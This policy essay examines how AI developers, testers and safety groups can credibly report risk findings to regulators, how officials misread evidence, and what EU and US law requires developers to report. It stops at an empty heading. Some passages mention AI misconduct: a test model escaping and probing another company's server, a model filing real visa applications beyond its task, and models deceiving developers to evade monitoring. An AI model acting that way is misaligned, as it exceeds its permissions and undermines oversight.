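Many reporting forms ask for a rating on three levels. A regulator might define them as equal thirds of the scale and take each rating at face value, responding with 0.17, 0.50 or 0.83. The developer would then rate everything up to 0.38 as "low". Once the regulator noticed, it would respond to "low" a little more strongly, and the developer would move its line to 0.42. These adjustments would continue until the line reached 0.53. No step would involve more than a small untruth, but "low" would end up covering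 more than half the scale instead of the third that the regulator defined.

A ten-point scale would not help, because the developer would use all ten points but the regulator could still extract only three categories from them. Kawamura models an authority consulting interested parties about a public project and finds that yes-or-no messages are a robust way to communicate when exaggeration is the main distortion. When a regulator wants opinions it cannot verify, it should therefore ask a few blunt questions whose answers would change what it does, such as whether the developer would release the model without its current safeguards. It should look for fine detail in what it can check, such as the number of successful runs.

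The gap also depends partly on what the regulator can do. If it can only do nothing or ban the model, a developer with a borderline finding has a great deal to lose by reporting it accurately. If it can order two more weeks of testing instead, the developer has much less to lose, so the gap is smaller and, as the table above shows, more categories are usable.

### An honest adviser with a reputation to protect

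A sender who shares the regulator's aims exactly can run into similar trouble if the regulator isn't sure that she does. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a social scientist who concludes that affirmative action is a bad remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker may take her for a racist and discount her advice on everything else, so she recommends affirmative action against her own judgement. She may do this even if she cares only about good policy, because she wants the policymaker to listen to her later advice. A policymaker who understands this learns nothing from her recommendation, even when it is sincere.

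Suppose a safety group advises a regulator on one model today and on others later. Today's model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the group's evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time. The regulator thinks the group is equally likely to be honest or to report "dangerous" whatever it finds.

| What the group says | What turns out to be true | Regulator's belief that the group is honest |
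|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | either | rises from 50% to 100% |
| "Dangerous" | dangerous | falls from 50% to 44% |
| "Dangerous" | safe | falls from 50% to 17% |

An honest group loses credibility when it warns the regulator, even if the warning is right. A biased group that always warns will flag every dangerous model, while an honest one flags only 80% of them, so a correct warning is slightly more likely to come from the biased group. The warning also raises the regulator's estimate of danger only from 50% to 60%, whereas a warning from a fully trusted group would raise it to 80%.

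With the squared losses that Morris uses, this honest group would suppress a true warning if it cared more than about twelve times as much about later decisions as about the present one. A group reporting on a single AI model is unlikely to care that much, but an organisation that expects to comment on dozens of them might. Morris proves that if the later decisions matter enough, the adviser conveys nothing today. He also points out that this happens only when today's decision is relatively unimportant, so the warnings at risk are moderate ones, and his model gives no reason to expect silence about an imminent catastrophe.

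Suspicion also makes a biased adviser behave better for a while and helps the regulator learn who is biased. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the parameter values.

The regulator suspects a developer of always saying "safe", so an honest developer has a reputational reason to sound more worried than it is. An alarming report from a company is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it looks if the company badly wants regulators to think it responsible.

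The trap depends on soft evidence, meaning an expert's judgement that nobody else can inspect. If the adviser can later prove what she saw, concern for her reputation encourages her to tell the truth. Morris adds that a decision maker would generally want to reward accuracy, or fix in advance how he will respond to each message, if he could.

### Good advice that nobody will take

*Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) tested how well people cope with a listener who wrongly doubts them. One of three pots in a row held a seed. The receiver chose which pot's sprinkler to run and earned $16 if that pot held the seed, $13 if the seed was one pot away and $10 if it was two away. The first sprinkler would run by default. An adviser knew where the seed was and earned the same as the receiver, but the receiver had only a one-in-three chance of hearing from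 the adviser. Otherwise a computer recommended the third sprinkler, wherever the seed was.

The third pot was also the least likely to hold the seed, so advice to switch to the third sprinkler had at most a 27% chance of being right. In the average round, 70% of receivers refused that advice but accepted advice to switch to the second sprinkler, so an adviser who knew that the seed was in the third pot did best by recommending the second.

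In the first round, only 21% of the 67 advisers followed the best strategy, while 63% always told the plain truth, which most receivers rejected. After twenty rounds, with feedback after each, the share following the best strategy had risen only to 45%. It rose to 78% when advisers could choose a separate recommendation for each way the receiver might respond. In a second experiment, Ballyk had 65 advisers predict the receivers' behaviour before some of the rounds, and the share giving the best advice was 36% to 84% higher than in the same rounds of the first experiment.

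Ballyk's advisers could send only a recommendation, so I wouldn't conclude from that work that a tester who finds a severe danger should call it moderate so the regulator will believe the report.

A tester who writes to a regulator can also send the evidence. The tester should state the finding without softening it and, in a separate paragraph, recommend a first step no larger than the regulator will accept. Predicting the regulator's reaction before writing should help the tester choose that step, but it should not change how the tester states the finding.

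### Experts who speak for everyone

An expert can lose credibility by caring about more people than each listener does. In *Communication Failure*, Colo and Pommey (2026) model a group whose members each profit from an activity that harms all of them. Their main example is greenhouse gas emissions. An expert who wants the best total outcome knows how bad the harm is but cannot prove it. Each member counts only its own share of the harm, while the expert counts everyone's. With ten identical members, the expert would want each member to believe the harm is ten times as large as it is, because only then would they cut back as much as the common good requires.

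The members can work this out, so they ignore the expert. Colo and Pommey say such experts "speak into the wind". They believe that real climate experts report truthfully, but argue that the audience's suspicion alone is enough to make truthful reports useless. Communication is more likely to fail when there are many members, when each one bears little of the harm, and when there is little uncertainty for the expert to resolve.

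The closest parallel in AI is an expert body that addresses several governments, each of which gains from its own companies' models and bears part of any global damage. A single regulator with a duty to the whole public is a better audience because it already considers most of the harm that the expert does. Colo and Pommey also cite surveys and experiments in which people's views of a source's interests and expertise predicted whether they believed it. Party loyalty had no additional predictive value after researchers accounted for those two factors.

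### Silence, and the declared conflict of interest

Regulators could protect themselves from senders with a stake in the outcome by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. The unravelling argument depends on their doing this, but in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, in either their actions or their stated beliefs, unless they received repeated feedback.

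In the earlier example with results from 1 to 10, a regulator that ignores what silence implies keeps guessing that an unreported result is 5.5, when the true average is 3. Repeated feedback would correct the guess, but a regulator rarely gets any because nobody later tells it what an unreported test showed. It can create some feedback by investigating a few cases of silence each year. A VoxEU summary of the experiment for a policy audience similarly concludes that consumers need help understanding what silence means.

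Another common protection is to make advisers declare their conflicts of interest. Across six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The burden of disclosure*, 2013) found that a declaration can lower people's trust in the advice and still increase the pressure on them to follow it. Some people feel obliged to help an adviser who has told them what he stands to gain. The pressure eased when someone else made the declaration, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

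Refusing advice can also feel like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same three researchers, reports three experiments with medical scenarios and a field experiment with money at stake for both parties. After an adviser declared a conflict of interest, people worried that turning the advice down would suggest they thought the adviser corrupt. The worry persisted whether the conflict was large or small and whether or not the law required the declaration. It diminished when an outside source disclosed the conflict.

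The effect is probably weaker on regulators than on patients and clients, because an official's job includes turning companies down. It may still matter in a small agency whose staff meet the same few developers every month. The remedy takes little effort in any case. The regulator's own staff can compile what each sender stands to gain, and officials can decide without the sender in the room.

Requiring advisers to declare conflicts of interest works better when they can avoid the conflicts. In three experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, the prospect of having to declare a conflict deterred advisers from accepting one. Earlier research found that when advisers could not avoid a conflict, declaring it tended to make them feel entitled to give more biased advice. Declarations will therefore probably work better for outside testers, who can often avoid having a financial interest in the model,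 than for its developer, who cannot.

### A developer with revenue at stake

The developer knows the model better than anyone, and it can prove much of what it knows. It also has an interest in safety, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and could end the business. For the most extreme findings, its aims may be close to the regulator's. Their aims probably differ most for serious but uncertain findings, where a restriction would certainly cost the developer money and the harm might never happen.

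Better testing can make the conflict worse. In *Competence and Advice*, Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024) study an adviser who prefers policy to stay near the status quo and holds evidence that a leader can check. The leader changes policy more in response to a more competent adviser, so that adviser has more to lose by revealing her evidence. In a wide range of cases, more competent advisers reveal less. By this logic, a developer known for excellent evaluations has a stronger motive to withhold an alarming result than a developer whose evaluations carry little weight with regulators.

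Compulsory disclosure solves this if the evidence already exists. But Denisenko and colleagues find that when advisers decide whether to gather evidence, compulsory disclosure can discourage competent advisers from gathering it. A law that makes developers hand over every result but lets them choose their tests could therefore produce fewer useful results. Such a law needs to require testing as well.

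To be believed, a developer should base as much of its report as it can on evidence instead of opinion. It can supply the counts, logs and settings behind each judgement, and name the people who disagreed with the conclusion. It can also say what response it wants and what it would lose under a stricter one, so that the regulator can judge how far their interests differ. Results that hurt the company deserve particular weight when they come with proof, since a company may otherwise sound worried in order to look responsible.

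### A tester that depends on access

A government tester has no model to sell, and may have seen results the public has not. But its access often depends on voluntary agreements, as CAISI's does, and a developer that dislikes one report can slow or narrow the next evaluation. The tester may also need the goodwill of officials who have already made up their minds.

*Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) models a sender who cares only about not appearing to disagree with the receiver. This sender discloses a finding only if it keeps the apparent disagreement below some limit. The disclosed findings tend to fit the starting opinion of whichever party is more confident. If a minister is sure that a model is harmless and the tester has no firm view, the minister will mostly hear results that support his opinion.

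Surprisingly, they find that the receiver learns more from a sender whose initial opinion is further from his own. A regulator that expects little danger might therefore benefit from hearing from testers who expect a lot. But senders prefer receivers who already agree with them, so this pairing is unlikely to happen on its own.

Testers can also be accused of industry capture by some critics and of alarmism by others. In Morris's simplest setting, with only two possible messages, opposite suspicions cancel out and an honest adviser can tell the truth. With more possible messages, he expects advice to cluster in the middle. A tester that rates model after model "moderate" may be protecting itself from both accusations.

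Several habits would help a tester's credibility:

- It can publish the terms of its access, including how many days it had, whether the safeguards were off, and what the developer refused to provide.
- It can disclose who read the draft and what changes they asked for.
- It can turn down the conflicts that it is able to avoid, such as payment by the developer or staff on loan from it.

However, good conduct cannot free a tester from depending on the developer for access to the model. Only a legal right to access would do that. If a tester has no such right, the regulator should treat its mild report as weaker evidence than an identical report from a tester that no developer can shut out.

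### A safety group suspected of alarmism

A safety group may look for dangers that nobody pays a developer to find, and it loses no sales by reporting them. But regulators may suspect it of wanting a stricter response whatever the evidence. In the worked example, a group that wants a response 0.05 stronger than the regulator does can also convey three distinct messages, but the boundaries are at 0.13 and 0.47, so the top category covers more than half the scale. The regulator can distinguish among the group's mild findings but not between a bad model and a catastrophic one, which is the distinction the group most needs to convey.

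Repeating the warning may not help. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) describes a dilemma in which people take consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign that the expert knows little. In the paper's model, the dilemma arises only when the expert has private information. In its experiments, the dilemma was worse than the theory predicted. A group that gives the same warning about every new model therefore risks looking biased, and one that softens its view after a new test risks looking poorly informed.

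The group can reduce both by publishing, before it tests a model, which results would make it more worried and which would make it less worried. Any later change in its view then follows a rule the regulator has already seen. It should also publish reassuring results as prominently as alarming ones. In Morris's model, correct warnings did not repair the group's reputation, because a group that always warned would have made them too, whereas a group biased towards alarm would be reluctant to call a model safe. Reassurance would lose its value if the group issued it only to look balanced, so the group should release the prompts, scoring rules and run records with every result so that anyone who doubts it can rerun the test.

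## How officials overreact to, discount or misuse risk findings

Unlike the regulator in the models so far, who mostly draws the right conclusion, real officials often draw the wrong one, even when the report is accurate and the arithmetic is simple. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave officials results about schools, wages, roads and health care and asked what they concluded. None of the experiments concerned AI, so applying their findings to a regulator reading a network test takes some guesswork.

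### Officials who are surer than they should be

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the banks' headquarters and by video call. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Each person estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment from 90%, assigning probabilities to a range of possible effects. They then saw two study results, randomly chosen to be better or worse on balance than their estimate, and estimated again.

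Vivalt and Coville found that people changed their views more in response to good news than to bad. After allowing for some noise in the answers, they estimated that good news got about 0.17 more weight on a scale where 0 means ignoring the new results and 1 means adopting them outright. When they kept only answers between 0 and 1, the difference fell to 0.08, which could be due to chance.

A gap of 0.17 causes only a small error in a single case. Suppose an official expects a model to succeed in 30% of network attacks, and gives reassuring results a weight of 0.60 and alarming ones 0.43. A result of 20% lowers her estimate to 24%, while a result of 40% raises it only to about 34%. If the two results are equally likely, her estimate will average about 29%, when it should average 30%.

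Overconfidence was the larger problem. Vivalt and Coville estimate that a typical respondent who had seen six studies would think the programme 9% more effective than the evidence justified, and that their range of plausible effects would be 31% too narrow. The policymakers also started out more optimistic and more certain than the researchers, though they knew less about the programmes. This is a problem if testers are reluctant to disagree with a confident minister.

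Respondents to the same survey also divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw less precise results for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to them and 5.7 points more to research. This more encouraging result shows that officials can respond sensibly to uncertainty when they can fund more research.

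In these experiments, good news meant that a programme worked. A safety regulator would presumably see a low score as good news, but an official who has promised economic growth from AI may welcome a high one.

### Numbers that contradict a belief

Politicians make larger errors when the numbers are about something they already care about. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, ran survey experiments with 954 Danish city councillors. In one, 107 parents were satisfied with one school and 32 were dissatisfied, while 47 were satisfied with another and 9 were dissatisfied. The second school did better, with 84% satisfied against 77%, but a hasty reader might compare only 107 with 47.

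When the schools were named A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. Other councillors saw the same numbers with the schools labelled "public" and "private". Across the school experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, councillors were right 84–98% of the time when the numbers supported their views, but only 38–61% of the time when the numbers contradicted their views most. Ordinary Danes who took the same survey showed a similar, slightly weaker pattern.

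More evidence didn't help. In a further experiment, councillors compared public and private rehabilitation centres using one, three or five lines of figures, all favouring the same centre. When the private centre did better, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the evidence increased, mostly because supporters got better at reading the table while opponents changed little. The pattern was similar but not statistically significant when the public centre did better.

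Baekgaard and colleagues accept that prior knowledge could explain some of the results for schools and roads, although they had asked respondents to judge only by the table. A councillor who distrusts private schools, for example, might have good reasons to doubt one satisfaction survey. But the researchers think prior knowledge cannot explain why additional evidence increased the influence of the councillors' attitudes. The data were also fictitious, and wrong answers had no consequences. Dahlmann and Petersen, two members of the team, add in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that unambiguous evidence does change politicians' attitudes if it keeps coming for long enough.

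Another hundred pages of test results may therefore do little in the short run to persuade a minister who is sure that AI models are harmless. It might help more if his staff first read the table without the developer's name or the word "AI" on it, since the councillors' politics no longer affected how they read the results once the labels were neutral. The Danish team did not test this as a remedy.

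Civil servants have this problem too. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. Some saw a table of results for a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as the results of raising the minimum wage. Of those shown the skin cream table, 65% read it correctly, compared with only 45% of those shown the minimum wage table, which is worse than guessing.

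Ideology explains part of this. Staff who opposed redistribution did better when the table showed that the minimum wage had lowered poor people's incomes, and staff who favoured redistribution did better when it showed that incomes had risen. Moving from one end of the ten-point opinion scale to the other changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 13 or 14 percentage points. But an opinion that hurts accuracy on one version of the table helps on the other, so ideology alone should not lower the average by 20 points. The minimum-wage question may have been harder to think about.

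Training in economics made correct answers more likely, but working on poverty did not. Discussion may also help. Banuri and colleagues had 81 government economists answer a question alone in the morning, and most of them answered it again in pairs that afternoon. Accuracy rose by 12%, though some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone had already seen the question.

### Why some findings cause too much alarm

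The errors described so far mostly favour what the official already believed or hoped. Research on the public suggests that frightening findings can instead push people away from what they believed or hoped, especially when experts disagree.

Viscusi's *Smoking status and public responses to ambiguous scientific risk evidence* describes a survey in which adults imagined moving to one of two areas. In one, two groups of scientists gave different estimates of the cancer risk from air pollution, and in the other, the risk was known precisely. A computer program adjusted the known risk until the respondent found the two areas equally attractive. Respondents gave too much weight to the higher of the two estimates, though smokers did so less than nonsmokers. The credibility of the sources could not fully explain the overweighting.

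Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious network attack at 2% and a government tester puts it at 10%. An official who trusts them equally should estimate about 6%. An official who gives the higher figure three-quarters of the weight will estimate 8%, and may order a restriction that a 6% risk would not justify.

The official may have a good reason to trust the tester more, since the developer gains from a low estimate. The survey's results could also be interpreted another way. Someone who dislikes uncertainty would accept a higher known risk to avoid it, even if he believed the uncertain risk was exactly average. The survey's theory treats the known risk he accepts as his estimate of the uncertain one, so it would count his dislike of uncertainty as alarm.

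In *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, Cameron (2002) surveyed 608 students, who forecast future temperatures, saw forecasts attributed to government scientists and environmental groups, and then revised their own. On average, the students did not overreact, but they did not follow the textbook rules for combining evidence either. In Cameron's model, people move back towards their own earlier opinion as the gap between outside forecasts widens.

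If officials behave like Cameron's students, a public dispute between a developer and a tester would not change whether they are worried. If they behave like Viscusi's respondents, it would make them more worried, whether or not they were worried before. Neither sample consisted of officials, so the evidence does not show which is more likely.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has another explanation of alarm, which he calls probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. An official with this tendency would order the same restrictions for a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster as for a 1-in-100,000 chance.

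Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that judging a danger by the examples that come to mind can push people towards action when they recall an example and inaction when they don't. A regulator might therefore take run 37, in which the model probed another company's server, very seriously in the month after a well-known break-in, but might have given it little attention a year earlier.

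It is sometimes unfair to accuse an official of probability neglect, because the official may have no usable probability to consider. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2019) notes that precise estimates of low probabilities require large samples, which is a particular problem with new risks. Run 37 was the only escape in 50 runs. If the runs are independent, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 9. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs without an escape. An official who asks for precautions in the meantime may understand the figures well.

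Wording can also change how much risk officials accept. Banuri and colleagues asked development staff to choose between two treatments for a disease, one with a guaranteed result and the other a gamble. 22% chose the gamble when the question gave the number of people each treatment would save, compared with 65% when it gave the number who would die.

### Mad cow disease

British officials made a serious mistake when they discounted the risk from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. BSE gradually destroys the brains of cattle and always kills them. It probably spread through feed that contained meat and bone meal from infected animals. Cattle can carry it for three to five years without visible signs. From the early 1990s, Britain had thousands of cases a year.

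The government had to judge whether people could catch mad cow disease from beef. Scientists did not expect the disease to spread from cattle to humans, but it did, causing a fatal brain illness called variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. In *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*, Aldy and Viscusi (2013) write that scientists and officials were slow to identify and acknowledge the danger to people. They say official efforts to dismiss the risk fell short of any reasonable standard of public welfare.

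Once the link was clear, estimates went to the other extreme. One prominent British scientist said the disease would kill between 500 and 500,000 British consumers, a range too wide to guide most decisions. By early 2013 it had killed about 200 people worldwide, fewer than half the lowest estimate. The count may not be final, since some researchers predicted further waves of deaths over the following decades.

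The officials who played down the danger were therefore wrong about whether people could catch the disease, and the most alarming forecasts of deaths were far too high. Neither error excuses the other. Before anyone knew how many people would die, beef eaters could not recognise infected meat in a shop or restaurant, and they depended on the government to tell them what it knew.

The government also lost its credibility. According to Aldy and Viscusi, the public came to see it as captured by the agricultural industry. An official might play down a risk to protect farmers, to prevent a panic, or because he thinks the risk is small. People outside the government cannot easily tell which, and many in Britain assumed officials were protecting farmers. Even an official who only wants to avoid needless fear should expect the same suspicion if his reassurance turns out to be wrong, and people will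 be less likely to believe his next reassurance, even if it is true.

The United States had no comparable crisis, but Aldy and Viscusi give its regulators little credit for this. American cattle were less exposed, and the government had years of warning from Britain. Even so, it did not systematically assess the domestic risk until late in the episode and never fully compared the costs and benefits of its BSE rules.

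The US Department of Agriculture also stopped a company from collecting evidence. After foreign buyers became worried about American beef, Creekstone Farms wanted to test its own cattle for BSE. The department prohibited private testing, and the company challenged the ban in court and lost. Aldy and Viscusi consider the ban ill-considered because American beef exports had plummeted and testing would have helped companies meet foreign requirements. A regulator worried about what a test might suggest to the public can therefore prevent anyone from running it, as well as ignore its results.

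### How to recognise an overreaction

The absence of a feared disaster is weak evidence that an official overreacted. Suppose a regulator can delay a model's release for a month while the developer improves its safeguards. The delay costs $20 million and halves the chance of an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of an attack would otherwise be more than 4%, because half of 4% of $1 billion is $20 million.

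Suppose a regulator is right to delay a model's release because there is a 5% chance of an attack. Even without the delay, there would be no attack 19 times out of 20. Critics could truthfully say that nothing had happened, and many people would conclude that the regulator had panicked. A regulator that did nothing would usually look sensible for the same reason.

Judging the decision fairly requires knowing what the finding was, how likely the official thought the harm was, and what downsides the response had. An official overreacted by his own estimate if he ordered the delay when he put the chance of harm at 1%, and he neglected the danger if he put it at 10% and did nothing. If he thought the chance could be anywhere between 1% and 10%, another week of testing might be better than either choice, as long as it had few downsides and could narrow the range.

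Some of the US government's choices in 2026 cannot yet be judged this way. Whether September's voluntary accord with six technology companies was too weak a response depends on which findings officials had seen by then and what drawbacks they expected from binding rules. The White House's reported request for informal reports from the US testing centre is also hard to assess, because that would require comparing a particular test result with what the White House received and how it responded.

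### Findings that serve another purpose

An official can also read a finding correctly and use it to advance a different goal. Aldy and Viscusi explain that this is hard to spot with trade bans, because a ban that may protect consumers also protects domestic producers from competition. If a foreign country reports an infected cow and shoppers cannot tell foreign beef from domestic beef, domestic farmers have a reason to demand an import ban.

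If one company's AI model is found to have a dangerous capability, its rivals could use the finding to seek restrictions that benefit them. The regulator should then check whether the rivals' own models have the same capability. Restrictions can be justified even when rivals profit from them, so the regulator shouldn't reject a request because of the rivals' motive alone.

Misuse can also happen inside an agency. Banuri and colleagues write that policy professionals are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers, setting a meeting's agenda to influence its outcome, and choosing the evaluations that suit a project. They also describe staff burying debatable assumptions in footnotes and appendices. None of these practices requires falsifying a result. Banuri and colleagues do not measure how common they are.

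Christensen and Moynihan describe a subtler version, in which people accept that information is true but play down its importance because it does not support the conclusion they want. An official may do this without noticing, so it is hard to distinguish from deliberate misuse.

The signs below are inferred from this evidence, but nobody has tested them on regulators. Each can have an innocent explanation, so a developer or tester who notices one should ask about it before concluding that the official is mishandling the finding.

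| What the official does | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| Describes the worst outcome in detail but will not estimate how likely it is, even roughly | Alarm |
| Adopts the highest of several estimates without asking how the testers reached it | Alarm |
| Wants the same restriction whether the chance of harm is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 | Alarm |
| Accepts 50 runs as enough to clear a model but too few to raise a concern | Dismissal |
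| Keeps asking for more evidence but cannot name a result that would change the decision | Dismissal |
| Treats the absence of an attack so far as proof that the warning was wrong | Dismissal |
| Uses the finding to justify a measure proposed long before, which would do little about the danger | Another purpose |
| Restricts one company but ignores a rival whose model got the same result | Another purpose |
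| Quotes the score in public but leaves out whether the safeguards were on | Another purpose, or a misunderstanding |

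## Deciding what must be reported, and to which authority

The law already decides part of what developers must report, so they cannot wait until they know how officials will react. Reporting duties are in force in the EU and California, and start in New York and Illinois at the beginning of 2027. Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong, usually within days, and scheduled reports when they release a model or at regular intervals. A dangerous ability that testers find before it has hurt anyone normally belongs in a scheduled report, though developers may not have to report it at all.

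### The European duties

Article 55 of the AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for frontier models. According to Kodama and Chen, its safety rules apply to any company that used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The company must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incident. It reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, according to the clause reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

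An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A model that breaks into a company's network may cause none of the harms listed in the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" in the definition appears to mean physical objects, so a compromised server might not count as harm to property.

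The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and says it will follow its own interpretation. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also includes cybersecurity breaches. Where the Act requires reporting "without undue delay", the Code sets deadlines of 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must still report under Article 55 but has no fixed deadline.

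The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office a model report before they put a model on the EU market. This report is the natural place for a dangerous test result that has harmed nobody. LawAI notes that the Code calls for evaluation results for the model "fully elicited". In the mock-network example, the developer would have to report the 62% it measured with safeguards off and better tools, not just the 4% that ordinary customers would get. But a developer that never puts the model on the market does not have to send a model report, even if the model is dangerous.

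### The state laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois all require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

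- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

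Only deception can qualify before serious harm has occurred.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell whichever authority can deal with it, which may be the police. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 allow 72 hours. Both take effect at the beginning of 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

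Large developers in California must also submit two scheduled reports. One is a public transparency report, due when they release a new or substantially modified model. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, it must include their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The other is the regular summary of risks from internal use of their models. The bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a confidential channel for these summaries. LawAI sees a weakness in the summary requirement, which covers only the assessments a developer chooses to make. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing risks less thoroughly.

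| Source of the duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach on the Commission's reading | Without undue delay. For signatories: 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 (cybersecurity breach), 10 (death), 15 (other serious harm) | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Confidential, but the Commission can share it with countries that have a confidentiality agreement | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
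| EU Code of Practice, model report | Putting a model on the EU market | Before launch | AI Office | As above | As above |
| California SB 53, incidents | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services. For imminent danger, any appropriate authority | Exempt from public-records law. The state can share it with the federal government and some state bodies | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
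| California SB 53, internal use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential, with no authority to share it further | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53, transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | At or before release | The public | None | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
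| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Same definition of critical safety incident as California | 72 hours | State authorities | Each state's own rules | Each state's own penalties |
| Federal key practices | Control incident or near-miss | None, but after any mandatory report | The testing centre CAISSI and the National Security Agency | No guidance on legal privilege | None (voluntary) |
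| White House task force | Incident involving a developer's model | "Immediately" | Channel still being designed in October 2026 | Not settled | None of its own |

Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum EU fine shown in the table for general-purpose models. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the same figures for failures to report under the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems. Across the Act, fines range from €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover to €35 million or 7%, according to The Indian Express.

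California's maximum fine is small by comparison. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, it is 0.2% of annual revenue per violation. A developer can also be fined for breaking a promise in its own published safety framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

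### What Washington asks for

The US has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour that a developer finds in testing. The broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026 that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose such behaviour publicly unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers the rules of a particular industry. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. These rules protect shareholders and customers, so they cover a dangerous model only if it affects one of those groups.

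The October key practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are much broader, but they are voluntary. The agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent that moves physical machinery in unauthorised ways or contacts outsiders without permission. According to National Law Review's summary, a developer should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if those systems were not its final target. The developer's voluntary report to CAISSI and the NSA should focus on what the agent did without permission and why.

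Slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments for learning and prevention. Sharing a near-miss with CAISSI is mostly information sharing, which helps explain why it differs from what the state laws require. It may still have legal consequences, because the practices are likely to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, according to the National Law Review article.

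The White House has asked for more than the agencies did. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces the demand to a disclosure by Anthropic in October. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

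The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Hoefer says the task force's remit includes breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards). This remit is broader than that of the key practices, whose definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker.

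Without a reporting statute, a demand to report is hard to call a requirement, but a developer that depends on federal contracts or goodwill may comply anyway. It still needs to know what counts as an incident and whom to call. Congress could settle both questions. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would set a 72-hour deadline, and *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that three of the bill's four reporting triggers can be met without any harm occurring.

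### What developers have promised

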